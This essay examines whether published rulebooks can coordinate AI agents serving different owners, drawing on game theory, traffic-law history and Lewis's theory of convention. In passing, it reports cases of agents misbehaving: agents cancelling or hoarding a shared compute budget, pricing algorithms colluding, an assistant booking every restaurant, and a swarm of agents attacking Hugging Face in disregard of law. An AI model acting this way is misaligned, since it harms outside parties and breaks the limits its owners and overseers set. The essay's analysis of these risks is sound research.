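# Can shared rulebooks coordinate many independently built AI agents?

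## What is a shared rulebook for AI agents, and what problem is it meant to solve?

A shared rulebook for AI agents is an explicit, published set of rules on how agents must, may or must not act towards one another in a shared environment. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal given by a person or organisation by taking actions, such as booking an appointment or changing code, rather than only giving advice as a chatbot would. Its owner is the person or organisation that it acts for and that could be held responsible for its conduct. The road traffic code is a familiar model. Strangers driving cars from rival makers to different places can cross the same junction because the same few rules apply to them all.

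Shared rulebooks have become a practical concern because AI agents have begun to interact. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) says that interactions between agents in codebases and markets will soon increase, and notes that current institutions assume oversight at human speed. Many of these agents are independently built, meaning that they come from different developers or act for different owners, and they have no common designer or guaranteed common goal.

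*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) illustrates the problem with a simulated computing cluster where four researchers each leave a night's work to their own agent. The jobs need 288 million tokens, the units of text used to measure usage, but the budget is only 100 million. Nadia's jobs (72 million) supply evidence for a launch review on Monday. Viktor wants ten experiments for a paper (54 million), though the later ones add less than the first few. Omar has routine checks (72 million) and will accept a partial set. Rosa readily admits that her job (90 million) could wait until Friday.

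Anyone who read all four requests could draft a decent plan in minutes: postpone Rosa's job, drop Omar's, and run all of Nadia's and half of Viktor's, for a total of 99 million. But each agent starts with only its own owner's request. Every job starts automatically and needs about fifteen hours. If each agent keeps its owner's jobs running, as a loyal agent reasonably might, the budget runs out after about five hours with every job unfinished. Over 25 scenarios of this type, teams of Claude agents that could message one another delivered less than half the value of a single agent serving everybody. Patients' agents sharing one clinic's full calendar also did worse than a single scheduler.

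The simulated cluster had a written policy. It set the budget and a limit on speed, and it let any agent cancel any job, with the cancellation logged under that agent's name. A rulebook is meant to add the rules this policy lacked, on whose jobs should give way and whether an agent must ask before it cancels somebody else's.

### Rules of conduct, and what they are not

"Rules" and "standards" can refer to several related things. One is a protocol, a technical format for exchanging messages. The agents on the cluster gave their commands through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to tools, which specifies how an agent sends a cancellation but not when it should. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) mostly proposes infrastructure at this level: identifiers for individual agents, certificates that vouch for what an agent can do, communication channels, and mechanisms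 that hold agents to their commitments. Rules of conduct may well need such infrastructure, much as a speed limit needs number plates, but the infrastructure alone doesn't determine what the rules are.

A convention is a regular way of acting that each party prefers to follow as long as the others do, even though another way would have worked too. Nobody has to write it down. A norm is a shared standard of behaviour that others expect an agent to meet, and breaking it may bring a sanction, meaning a penalty for the agent or its owner. A rulebook can record an existing convention or start a new one. It can also require something that no party would do unprompted, but such a rule is much harder to make work.

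Developers already write another kind of rules. A company's policy or "constitution" describes the character its model should have, such as being honest, careful, and helpful within limits. It covers only that company's models and mainly concerns how they relate to the people they serve. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, call this the "vertical" problem, in which one party clearly has authority over the other. They contrast it with "horizontal" problems, in which several parties each have preferences that ought to count.

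AI agents can have good character and still be unable to settle questions among themselves, such as who goes first. *Emergent Machina Sapiens Urge Rethinking Multi-Agent Paradigms in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) gives the example of a delivery robot that must weigh speed against safety on a pavement it shares with pedestrians. Suppose two such robots, from two firms, meet where the pavement narrows, and both wait because they have instructions to be considerate. A rule about who goes first would get them moving, but only if it binds both makes of robot.

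A rulebook can cover more than such rules of precedence. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) include under rules and governance the actions an environment permits, the information agents can see, how disputes are settled and what happens after a violation. They count a group of agents as a society only if it has rules and governance. They regard agents that deal with each other across the open internet through improvised channels as a crowd, however often they interact.

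### The road and the lake

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, distinguishes two basic purposes for rules of interaction.

Suppose two drivers approach each other on an empty road, and each can keep left or right. Each cell in the table shows driver A's payoff, then driver B's. The numbers are illustrative.

| | B keeps left | B keeps right |
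|---|---|---|
| **A keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a coordination game, in which the parties do best by matching or fitting their choices to each other. If both drivers keep left, or both keep right, neither gains by switching alone. Such a set of choices is called an equilibrium. The game has two equally good equilibria and a poor one, in which each driver tosses a coin and they meet head-on half the time. Both drivers want a rule, and either rule will do. Once each driver expects the other to follow the rule, following it is also in that driver's own interest.

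In some coordination games, the players prefer different rules. When two drivers meet at a bridge wide enough for one car, both would rather have one car wait than collide, but each wants the other to wait. They disagree about which priority rule to have, but once a rule exists it still holds, because neither driver gains by driving into oncoming traffic.

Suppose two boats fish the same lake. A light catch is worth 4 to the boat that takes it, and a heavy catch is worth 7. Each heavy catch also thins the stock, which reduces the value of future catches by a total of 4. The two boats share this loss equally.

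| | B fishes lightly | B fishes heavily |
|---|---|---|
| **A fishes lightly** | 4, 4 | 2, 5 |
| **A fishes heavily** | 5, 2 | 3, 3 |

Whatever B does, A earns one unit more by fishing heavily (5 instead of 4 if B fishes lightly, 3 instead of 2 if B fishes heavily), and the same is true for B. The only equilibrium is therefore the bottom right cell, where both fish heavily, although both would prefer the top left, where both fish lightly. This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each party gains by defecting but all lose if everyone does. The problem gets worse with more boats. With a hundred on the lake, a boat that fishes heavily bears only a hundredth of the damage it causes, so its private gain rises from 1 to 2.96, but each boat still earns only 3 if they all fish heavily.

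Suppose someone publishes one rule for the road and another for the lake. "Keep left" works once drivers expect each other to follow it. That expectation is not enough for "fish lightly", because the rule does not change the payoffs in the table, and a boat that breaks it while the other obeys still gets 5, the highest payoff. The lake rule needs something that changes the payoffs or the available actions. A reliably collected fine of more than 1 unit would be enough for two boats, and a hundred boats would need a fine of nearly 3. The alternative is regimentation, which means building the environment so that a forbidden action cannot be carried out, for example by allowing only nets too small for a heavy catch.

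Most real situations mix the two. If players only rank the outcomes, there are 144 distinct games with two players and two options each, and Dafoe and colleagues point out that the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. The computing cluster is also a mixed case, because all four owners would gain from an agreed order of priority, but each would gain a little more from being exempt from it.

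### Why aligning each agent does not settle the matter

Most work on AI safety concerns alignment, the effort to make a system pursue what the people responsible for it intend. But agents that are each aligned can still produce bad results as a group. The boats on the lake, for example, could each be serving their owners perfectly. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) argues that good behaviour by the components does not always yield good behaviour by the whole, so one has to assess the whole separately.

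*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of groups of agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion.

Miscoordination happens when agents fail to work together despite having the same goal. In one experiment, researchers trained one language model on American driving practice, in which cars pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian practice, in which they pull over to the left. When paired in simulation, the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 trials, compared with 2 of 40 for the same models without the special training. The models (versions of GPT-3.5) are now obsolete, but the same problem can arise between more capable ones, because each model had learned a workable convention and the failures came from the conflict between the two.

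Conflict covers failures among agents whose goals differ. Hammond and colleagues use the word broadly, for any outcome in such a setting that could have been better for someone without being worse for anyone else, including overfishing and war. An everyday example is an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes so that its owner can decide later. The assistant serves its owner well, so it is aligned in the vertical sense, but if every assistant did this, nobody could book a table.

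In collusion, agents cooperate when they should not, at the expense of someone outside the arrangement. Adaptive pricing software spread among German petrol stations from 2017, and investigators found that it raised margins by 28% in duopolies. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) cites simulations in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high without communicating, and later work that found the same with agents built on language models. This complicates the case for shared rules, because a rulebook gives agents the stable expectations about each other's behaviour that a cartel needs. A rulebook for a market would have to forbid some forms of cooperation as well as enable others.

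All three failures can occur even among agents whose owners are decent and whose software does as it is told. Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, an essay in the magazine *Noema*, add that such agents will also operate alongside worse-behaved ones. In their parable, a hundred fishing boats leave harbour and hear on the radio that whales are near. Ninety turn back, some from conscience and some for fear of a fine. The other ten sail on and come home with full holds, and Bariach and Law ask how many boats will turn back next time.

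They argue that a collection of aligned agents need not add up to an aligned collective, and that no real environment will contain only aligned agents. Some agents will follow different values, some will have gone rogue, and some will never have had good values. They use the term "unruly swarms" for populations whose joint behaviour cannot be predicted by aligning each member individually. Among people, reputation and law help to support restraint, but agents, they write, have no such social fabric yet. They compare the result to the state of nature in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651), where life without a common power means constant strife. They want as much serious investment in the conditions under which agents interact as in the agents themselves.

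The parable is more persuasive about fishing in a shared lake than about choosing a side of the road to drive on. If ten drivers in a hundred ignored the side-of-the-road rule, they would not benefit as the rule-breaking fishers do. Restraint is a disadvantage only where agents can gain by breaking the rule, so the essay's pessimism applies to social dilemmas and should not be extended to every interaction between agents.

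### Could the agents work it out for themselves?

One reasonable argument against writing a rulebook is that capable agents will make their own arrangements. Hammond and colleagues accept much of this argument. They note that when agents share a goal and can communicate, one can announce what it will do and the others can adapt, and none has a reason to lie. The researchers also expect miscoordination to become rarer as models improve. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) argues that the elaborate prompts behind many multi-agent systems are temporary. Baronchelli and colleagues found direct evidence that agents can coordinate on their own. When they rewarded language-model agents for choosing the same name as their partner, whole populations settled on shared names without being instructed to.

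Another objection is that individual agents must be got right first. In a forum discussion titled *no amount of cooperation philosophy is going to save us*, one commenter sees no group dynamic in a swarm of agents that attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because each agent put its goal ahead of obeying the law or avoiding damage. The objection seems right as far as it goes. A rulebook is useless for agents that ignore every rule, unless the environment itself can stop them. Alignment is therefore necessary, but the restaurant bookings show that it is not enough.

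The argument from capability is strong for the road but weak for the lake. Epoch AI's examples are teams of agents that one company runs on one task, so the agents don't serve rival owners. Hammond and colleagues warn that where interests diverge, greater skill may make matters worse, because a more capable agent is also better at getting its owner an extra share. Communication doesn't guarantee cooperation either, since the agents on the cluster could message each other and still failed. Better training might have prevented this, but it would have to work across every developer whose agents share the cluster, and that already requires some agreement between developers on what to train for.

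Arrangements that agents reach unaided may also be bad. In the naming experiments, a population could develop a strong preference for one name that no single agent had shown, so examining each agent separately would not have revealed it. This hardly matters for names, but it matters a good deal for prices or for the terms on which an agent will deal with a stranger. Baronchelli worries that each owner authorised the bargains, but nobody authorised the terms that came to prevail across all of them. A published rulebook at least has an author people can complain to.

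### Three tests

Whether a rulebook could do better depends on three tests. The cluster can illustrate all three, using a hypothetical rule that jobs with a deadline go ahead of jobs that can wait.

A rulebook is stable if an agent that expects the others to comply would itself choose to comply. This is true on the road but doubtful on the cluster, because an agent whose job can wait loses a night by yielding and may get nothing in return.

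A rule that is not stable by itself has to be enforceable. Someone must be able to detect a breach, trace it to an owner and impose a penalty, or else design the system so that the breach is impossible. The cluster's log of cancellations is a first step toward tracing breaches, but no penalty follows from it.

The last test is resistance to exploiters, agents that profit from others' compliance, from gaps in the rules, or from misuse of the enforcement system. The deadline rule does badly on this test because any agent can claim a deadline, and the cluster has only agents' own reports to go on. If the rule also let agents cancel jobs that break it, an exploiter could accuse Nadia's agent of inventing the Monday review and cancel that agent's forty jobs.

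## How did road traffic come to have a written code?

The written code for road traffic developed piece by piece between the 1730s and the 1960s. Most of the rules were introduced to fix a particular problem, such as jams, collisions or signs that visitors could not read. They usually came with police, penalties or new road layouts, so it is hard to tell how much the written rules achieved on their own.

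### From local habit to city rules

Keeping to one side of the road began as a local habit, and nobody knows exactly how. Baldwin, in *Sweden Changes to Right-Hand Driving*, mentions the guess that riders wanted their sword hand free. Another is that the side depended on where the driver sat, with coachmen on the coach keeping left and postilions, who rode one of the horses, keeping right. Either side worked as long as everyone in the district kept to the same one.

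The earliest law that Baldwin found on which side of the road to keep to dates from 1736, in Saxony. England followed in 1756 with a law for crowded London Bridge. Denmark chose to keep right in 1793, and Britain made keeping left a general duty in 1835. Such laws settle how two drivers pass when they meet head-on, but drivers also need rules for who goes first at a crossing, how to turn, and where to stop.

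In 1900 New York had no such rules and no traffic police, and goods could take most of a day to cross town. Cabmen, truckmen and police officers quarrelled at the blockages, which the police sometimes cleared with their nightsticks. Nearly all of this traffic was horse-drawn. William Phelps Eno, a rich New Yorker who never learned to drive a car, remembered sitting in a jam of about a dozen carriages in 1867, when he was nine. A little order would have freed them, but neither the drivers nor the police knew what to do. Everyone in the jam wanted it to clear, so it was purely a coordination failure.

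Eno began campaigning in 1900 and in 1903 wrote a traffic code for New York that is often described as the world's first. He thought a workable system needed concise, simple and just rules with the force of law, circulated so widely that nobody could plead ignorance, and police trained and ordered to enforce them. He was just as interested in the layout of streets. At Columbus Circle, where accidents happened almost daily, vehicles went round in both directions until 1905, when they all began going the same way. New York tried one-way streets in 1908 on his advice. Drivers on a one-way street don't meet head-on, so they need no rule for doing so.

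### Britain's code of good manners

Britain required number plates and driving licences from the Motor Car Act 1903 onwards, but it left conduct on the road largely to courtesy. *Code, Culture, and Concrete* (Tennant, Neels and colleagues, 2021) finds little in either that Act or the Roads Act 1920 about how to behave towards other road users.

Courtesy did produce some useful customs, such as the arm signals London drivers developed for stopping and turning right. But a signal is only useful if the driver behind reads it the same way, and a visitor might not. In 1920 a government committee announced that it would make a uniform set of signals compulsory. The plan stalled, but in 1923 the government published a booklet of signals for drivers and police, so anyone could buy a written version of the London custom for a penny.

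The larger problem was the number of deaths. Britain began collecting national figures in 1926 and recorded 4,886 people killed on the roads that year. Mervyn O'Gorman, vice-chairman of the Royal Automobile Club, told a Royal Commission that the trouble was the lack of any "canon of custom". The Road Traffic Act 1930 adopted most of the commission's proposals. It created offences of dangerous and careless driving, required drivers to insure against injuring others, and provided for a Highway Code. It also abolished speed limits for cars, because so many drivers ignored the old limit that it was bringing the law into contempt. In 1934 Parliament introduced a limit of 30 miles an hour in towns.

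The first Highway Code went on sale on 14 April 1931 for a penny. It had 21 pages of advice, and in its foreword the transport minister called it "a code of good manners". O'Gorman was its chief architect.

### Signs for people from elsewhere

Cars soon took drivers well beyond the places whose driving habits they knew. In the United States, highway officials produced a manual of signs for rural roads in 1927, and a safety conference produced another for cities in 1930. A joint committee replaced both in 1935 with the *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices*, which specified the shape, colour and wording of signs for the whole country. Uniformity matters because a driver has only a second or two to recognise a sign.

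International agreements dealt with the same difficulty at frontiers. A conference in Paris in 1909 agreed on four warning signs, for bumps, bends, crossroads and level crossings. Conventions signed in Geneva in 1931 and 1949 covered more, and two signed in Vienna in 1968 cover the rules of the road and its signs and signals. None of these agreements set one side of the road for the whole world. The 1949 convention required only that each country use the same side throughout its territory, so Okinawa, which had driven on the right since the American occupation of 1945, moved back to the left in 1978 to match the rest of Japan.

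Traffic now keeps to the right in about 165 countries and territories and to the left in 75. The difference causes little trouble where the sea separates the two groups of drivers. A rulebook for AI agents could likewise allow local variation, provided that agents following different versions seldom meet, or can tell which version applies when they cross from one jurisdiction to another.

### What writing added to custom

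People who grew up with a road custom can follow it easily, but a newcomer has to infer it from what others do and may get it wrong. A published rule gives everyone the same instruction, so two drivers who have never met can each know what the other has been told to do.

A written code can also be taught and tested. An examiner can fail a driver for breaking a rule only if the rule is definite enough to state. Britain required tests for drivers of buses and other public vehicles under the 1930 Act, and for new drivers generally after an Act of 1934.

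After a crash, a court can judge the drivers' conduct against a written rule. The Highway Code serves this purpose even though it is not itself law. Its "must" rules restate legal duties found elsewhere, which it is an offence to breach, while its "should" rules are advice. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, which repeats a formula from the 1930 Act, ignoring the advice does not by itself make anyone liable to prosecution, but any party to a civil or criminal case may rely on the lapse as evidence for or against liability.

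Suppose a driver follows a van too closely and hits it when it brakes. The Code advises a gap of at least two seconds on a dry road. Leaving a shorter gap is not an offence in itself, but the van's owner can cite the advice in court as evidence that the driver was careless, and so can a prosecutor in a trial for careless driving. A legislature could give a rulebook for AI agents the same status, so that courts could use it in disputes between the agents' owners without treating every lapse as an offence.

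Drivers kept following unwritten customs after the rules were written down. In a survey of 8,971 people in 15 countries that Tennant and colleagues cite, 88% agreed that the road has unwritten rules. British drivers, for example, flash their headlights to let somebody else go first, although under the Code a flash should mean only "I am here". Tennant and colleagues also point out that drivers need judgement to apply the written rules. A driver who is blocking an ambulance may have to do something the rules normally discourage.

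Many road users hardly know the written code. Swedish researchers tested adults and schoolchildren in 1965 and 1966 and found large gaps in their knowledge of traffic law and signs. Most of these people presumably got about by copying those around them. That works until a rule changes, and in 1967 Sweden was due to switch from driving on the left to driving on the right.

### Sweden changes sides

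Sweden drove on the left until 1967, while its neighbours Norway and Finland drove on the right. In a 1955 referendum, 83% of voters chose to keep driving on the left. In May 1963, parliament voted to switch to the right anyway, by almost six to one.

Baldwin, an American highway official, explained why Sweden switched to driving on the right. In 1955, 1.5 million vehicles crossed the Swedish frontier, and forecasters expected 15 to 20 million in 1970. Accidents involving Swedish cars abroad and foreign cars in Sweden were rising faster than the number of crossings, which officials attributed to the difference in rules. Most Swedish cars already had the steering wheel on the left, which suits driving on the right.

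Delay had also made the change more expensive. Officials put the cost at 16 million kronor in 1943, 215 million in 1959 and over 600 million by 1967, far more than inflation would explain. Over half of the final sum went on converting vehicles, chiefly buses, whose doors were on the wrong side. The left-hand rule remained stable throughout, since no driver could switch to the right alone, and every new bus and junction made it harder for everyone to switch together.

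The government had to change, all at once, what every driver expected other drivers to do. It chose 5 a.m. on Sunday 3 September 1967, just after the schools reopened, so that teachers could help. The date was central to the publicity, according to 99% Invisible, a radio programme about design. So was a new sign with the letter H, for *höger* (right), which drivers could also stick inside their windscreens. Trivector's *Dagen då vi bytte sida* (2015) reports that mass media could reach about 90% of the population. Campaigners visited isolated, old, sick and disabled people at home, and produced special material for people who were blind or deaf or did not speak Swedish. This thoroughness mattered because drivers needed to trust that oncoming drivers had also heard about the change.

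The planners decided against letting people practise beforehand because, in simulations, drivers who switched from left to right and back to left made more mistakes than those who had stayed on the left. Workers prepared the roads for both systems at once. They painted the new markings in white, and drivers obeyed the old yellow ones until the day of the switch. New signs stood covered beside the road, and workers added the heads to some painted arrows only in the last few hours.

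Most traffic had to stay off the roads from one o'clock that morning, and the ban in Stockholm lasted 28 hours. At ten to five, every vehicle still on the road had to stop on the left. Drivers then crossed to the right and waited until five to continue. In the days that followed, nearly 150,000 volunteers without police powers stood at busy crossings in white cuffs to remind pedestrians which way to look.

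Old habits persisted. An official survey found that the average driver had slipped back to the left at least once, and in late October about twice as many pedestrians were looking the wrong way first as before the change. Even so, fatal accidents in the first two months were well below the usual rate for the season. Accidents of all kinds were about average, although cyclists and moped riders had more injuries than usual in the first weeks. Trafikanalys' *Vägtrafikskador 2014* (2015), a volume of official statistics, gives the number of people killed each year:

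| Year | Road deaths in Sweden |
|---|---|
| 1964 | 1,308 |
| 1965 | 1,313 |
| 1966 | 1,313 |
| 1967 (switch in September) | 1,077 |
| 1968 | 1,262 |
| 1969 | 1,275 |
| 1970 | 1,307 |

Deaths fell by 18% in the year of the switch, but by 1970 they had risen almost to their previous level. Heightened caution is a plausible explanation, since people who expect danger drive more carefully until the novelty wears off, but it is unlikely to explain the whole drop. There were 236 fewer deaths in 1967 than in 1966, and the switch was in place for only the last four months of 1967. If deaths were spread evenly over 1966, about 440 occurred in the same four months, so the switch would have had to prevent more than half of the usual number to account for the whole drop.

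From January 1967 pedestrians also had to obey traffic signals and use nearby crossings. On the day of the switch, the authorities lowered speed limits, to 40 kilometres an hour where the limit had been 50. These measures could have had a substantial effect of their own. The Swedish government's bill *Prop. 1967:111* (1967) credits the temporary speed limits that Sweden had used for over six years with a very good effect on serious accidents.

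Sweden's switch to driving on the right also does not explain the long decline in deaths that began in the 1970s. Trafikanalys' *Vägtrafikskador 2015* (2016) warns against crediting the switch, because deaths in the other Nordic countries also peaked in the 1960s and then fell, though those countries had driven on the right all along. The agency points to vehicle inspections from 1965, a new road safety authority in 1968, and uniform speed limits and compulsory seat belts in the early 1970s.

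Sweden's experience is strong evidence that a whole population can switch from one entrenched convention to another without disaster, given four years' notice and a great deal of money. Developers could update AI agents far more quickly than Sweden could retrain its drivers, but they would still have to agree on exactly when to switch. An agent that missed the update would be as dangerous as a driver who didn't know the rule had changed.

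### Who the street was for

Hardly any Swede would have gained by driving on the left when everyone else drove on the right. Other parts of the traffic code divided something scarce, so the choice of rule helped some people and hurt others.

Before about 1920, American city streets were open to everyone. People crossed where they liked, and children played in the roadway. Norton's *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders* describes how custom and the courts supported pedestrians. In 1921 an Illinois judge struck down a town's order that pedestrians use crosswalks or cross at right angles. Many people thought cars should adapt to the street. They had reason to, since well over 200,000 Americans probably died in traffic accidents in the 1920s, and about three in four of those killed in cities were on foot.

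*Street Rivals* (Norton, 2007) traces how this changed. In 1923, 42,000 people in Cincinnati signed petitions for a local law requiring every car to have a device that would shut off the engine at 25 miles an hour. This would have been regimentation, since the device would have made it impossible for drivers to break the limit. Car dealers and motoring groups paid for a huge campaign against the proposal, and voters rejected it by about seven to one. The proposal frightened the industry, which concluded that it had to change what people thought streets were for.

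New rules for pedestrians had so far failed. Cities painted crosswalks, which most people ignored, and some women in Kansas City hit policemen with their parasols when the officers tried to keep them out of the road. Motoring groups therefore promoted the word "jaywalker" for anyone who crossed in the wrong place. "Jay" was an insult for a country bumpkin. Boy Scouts handed out cards explaining the offence. In New York's safety parade, a clown played a jaywalker while a slow Model T repeatedly bumped him from behind.

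In January 1925, Los Angeles introduced a traffic ordinance that other cities copied. A traffic commission dominated by motoring interests had hired Miller McClintock, a doctoral student, to draft it. Downtown, pedestrians had to obey signals and stay within crosswalks. The local automobile club persuaded the city to delay enforcement while the club publicised the rules, and radio stations broadcast talks on them every night for a week. When enforcement began, police mostly blew whistles at offenders instead of fining them, so that passers-by would stare and laugh.

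In return, the ordinance let pedestrians stop a car at crossings without signals by raising a hand. Hardly anyone tried, because, as a newspaper remarked at the time, no pedestrian believed the cars would stop. This provision had the same legal force as the restrictions on pedestrians, but ridicule and the danger from oncoming cars helped enforce those restrictions, and drivers had little reason beyond the law to stop.

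The industry also tried to influence the record of who was to blame for accidents. Its trade association supplied newspapers with blank accident forms, collected the completed ones, and sent back statistics with its own conclusions. George Graham, who led the effort, had announced before the first forms came in that most accidents would be the pedestrian's fault. By November 1924 a New York traffic magistrate was complaining that it had become fashionable to blame jaywalkers for 70 to 90% of accidents.

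Norton argues against historians such as Scott Bottles, who hold that the public chose the car and the rules followed. The Cincinnati vote gives that view some support, since a large majority rejected a measure to restrict cars. But that vote followed a one-sided campaign, and in most cities the public never voted on the question. Norton's evidence shows at least that the outcome was open, and that the need for order on the street did not by itself require pedestrians to give way.

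Britain's rules turned out differently, although its motoring organisations were influential too. They advertised inside the covers of the first Highway Code, and O'Gorman wanted more control over where people crossed. Yet the Code still bars pedestrians from very few places, chiefly motorways. Since 2022 it has also ranked road users by how easily they get hurt. Those who can do the most harm bear the most responsibility, and drivers turning at a junction should give way to people waiting to cross. A rulebook for AI agents would involve similar choices about whose job runs first and who may interrupt whom, and the agents' owners with the most at stake would have strong reason to help draft it.

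### What surrounded the text

By the middle of the twentieth century, a driver who opened the Highway Code was looking at one part of a much larger system.

| Part of the system | What it added to the written rules |
|---|---|
| Number plates | A way to trace a vehicle to its owner |
| Licences and driving tests | Some assurance that drivers had learned the rules, and a permission that a court could withdraw |
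| Compulsory insurance | Compensation for victims whom the driver could not afford to pay |
| Police and courts | Detection, penalties and a decision in disputed cases |
| Signs and signals | A reminder of the rule at the place where it applies |
| Road design | Kerbs, islands and one-way streets that make some breaches difficult or pointless |

Historians cannot easily separate the effect of written traffic rules from the effects of other measures, because governments introduced them together. No city added a rulebook while leaving its police, signs and streets unchanged. The Act that provided for Britain's Highway Code also brought in compulsory insurance and new offences, and removed the speed limit. Eno's rules for New York came with a police force to apply them.

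Accident figures also do not show whether the Code worked. Hansard's *HC Deb 21 February 1968 vol 759 c113W* (1968) records the figures a British minister gave parliament for road deaths per thousand licensed vehicles. The rate was 3.2 in 1930, just before the Code appeared, and 3.8 in 1940. It then fell to 1.2 in 1950, 0.8 in 1960 and an estimated 0.5 in 1967. The wartime blackout may have raised the 1940 rate, and cars, roads and driver training all changed over the decades when the rate fell.

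The Swedish case is better documented than any of these, but it still leaves the question open. Sweden replaced one written rule with another on 3 September 1967, so the figures can show something about changing a rule, but nothing about the difference between a written rule and an unwritten custom.

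## Why do drivers, or agents, keep to a convention when nobody forces them?

A convention lasts because anyone who expects the others to follow it does best to follow it too, as in the example of two drivers on an empty road. It takes more explanation to show how a group arrives at one convention rather than another, and why it may keep a bad one for centuries.

### Lewis's definition

Most later writers on the subject start from *Convention* (1969) by the philosopher David Lewis. Lewis built on David Hume, who had noticed that two men rowing a boat keep the same stroke without promising each other anything, and he restated Hume's idea in the terms of game theory. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out the definition, a regular way of acting in a recurring situation is a convention in a group if:

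1. everyone conforms to it;
2. everyone expects everyone else to conform;
3. everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions;
4. everyone prefers that all conform, provided that at least all but one do;
5. some other regularity, incompatible with the first, would have satisfied the fourth condition too.

All of this must also be common knowledge, which means everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Lewis's final version allows for occasional exceptions.

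The fourth condition requires more than an equilibrium. Heavy fishing on the lake described earlier is an equilibrium, but each boat's crew would like the other to fish lightly, so it is not a convention in Lewis's sense. The fifth condition requires conventions to be arbitrary. Eating isn't a convention, even though everybody does it, because no group could have settled on not eating.

### How people pick one

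Two friends want to have dinner together but can't contact each other that day. They like two restaurants equally well, so neither has a reason to prefer one over the other. In John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's 1988 theory of how rational players choose between equilibria, each friend picks a restaurant at random, so they miss each other half the time.

People usually do better than that. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people when and where they would try to meet a friend in New York on a given day if they could not arrange it beforehand. Most chose noon at Grand Central Station. Schelling called a choice that stands out like this a focal point. Lewis thought precedent was a common source of focal points. If the friends happen to meet at the first restaurant once, it becomes the obvious place to try next time, and after a few more dinners there, neither of them considers the other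 restaurant.

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert objects that an option's standing out is no reason to choose it, because choosing it helps only if the other person does too. Brian Skyrms asks how it could become common knowledge that the other person will. These objections suggest that a focal point depends on habits of mind that the parties happen to share. They don't show that people fail to use focal points, and Schelling's respondents did use them.

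### Whether everyone must know that everyone knows

Lewis gave the first full philosophical analysis of common knowledge, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge*. To see why he wanted one, suppose a town changes the priority rule at a narrow bridge so that uphill traffic now goes first. Two drivers who have both read the announcement meet there. The uphill driver isn't sure that the other has read it, and stops to be safe. The downhill driver guesses this and goes. They have followed the old rule although both knew the new one. A large sign at the bridge would remove the doubt, because each driver could see that the other could see it.

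Critics reply that many conventions exist without this. Tyler Burge imagines an isolated society whose members believe, for religious reasons, that theirs is the only possible language. They don't know of any alternative, yet their language is surely conventional.

Experiments also support this. *The Evolution of Social Norms* (Young, 2015) describes one by Centola and Baronchelli, with between 24 and 96 people in each trial. In each of 25 rounds, two anonymous partners looked at a picture of a face and each proposed a name for it. They earned a reward if the names matched and paid a small penalty if not. Participants didn't know how the group was connected and saw only their own partners' proposals. In a typical trial where anyone could be paired with anyone, everyone was using the same name by round 24. Where people were paired only with their four nearest neighbours on a ring, five names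 had become established in different parts of the ring by round 10, with disagreement at the borders between them. Language-model agents, as mentioned earlier, can settle on names in much the same way.

A convention can therefore form and last among parties who know very little about each other. Common knowledge matters more when a group wants to change a convention on a particular day, as Sweden did when it switched to driving on the right in 1967, because nobody has past behaviour under the new rule to learn from.

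### Whether a convention creates an obligation

Gilbert also thinks Lewis left out the word "ought". She describes a social circle with a convention of sending thank-you notes after dinner parties, though few people still send them. Lewis would have to deny that this is a convention, because hardly anyone conforms. Gilbert thinks it is still a convention because people in the circle ought to send the notes.

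Lewis anticipated this. He argued that if others expect and want someone to conform, and conforming suits that person too, then other things being equal the person ought to conform, and that those who don't will meet reproach or distrust. Gilbert answers that this shows only that conventions tend to become norms. Rational agents could keep a convention going without thinking of it as a duty or punishing anyone.

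That possibility counts against Lewis's definition, but it is encouraging for rulebooks, because software could keep to one side of the road even if it has no sense of obligation. An agent needs that sense, or some substitute for it, only when it would gain by breaking the rule.

### What a traffic light adds

Two cars reach a crossing from different roads. A driver who goes while the other waits gets a payoff of 1, a driver who waits gets 0, and if both go, they crash and each gets −10.

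| | B goes | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes** | −10, −10 | 1, 0 |
| **A waits** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

The game has two lopsided equilibria, in which one driver always goes and the other always waits, and a symmetric one, in which both go with the same probability. If B goes with probability *p*, A can expect (1 − *p*) − 10*p*, or 1 − 11*p*, from going and 0 from waiting. A is indifferent when *p* is 1/11. The same is true for B, so in the symmetric equilibrium each goes one time in eleven. Both then wait 83% of the time, they crash about once in 121 encounters, and each averages 0, the same as if neither ever crossed.

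Now add a traffic light that shows green to one road and red to the other, each with probability one half. A driver who sees red knows the other has green and will go, so she would lose 10 by going too. A driver who sees green knows the other will wait, so she would give up 1 by waiting. Neither gains by disobeying, and each now averages 0.5. The light can't physically stop a car, but it gives both drivers a shared signal to base their choices on, so that one goes while the other waits.

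Robert Aumann introduced this idea in 1974, and it is now known as a correlated equilibrium. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, defines it through a random device that suggests an action to each player. The suggestions are in equilibrium if no player can gain by departing from them while the others obey. For a suggested action *a* and any alternative *b*, the condition is

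Σ *p*(*a*, *s*) · *u*(*a*, *s*) ≥ Σ *p*(*a*, *s*) · *u*(*b*, *s*)

where *s* stands for the suggestions to the other players, *p* is the probability of each combination, *u* is the player's payoff, and the sum runs over every possible *s*. At the crossing, the condition for a driver with a red light is ½ × 0 ≥ ½ × (−10), and for a driver with a green light it is ½ × 1 ≥ ½ × 0. Both hold. There is even some slack, since going on green still pays as long as the chance that the other driver will run the red is below 1/11.

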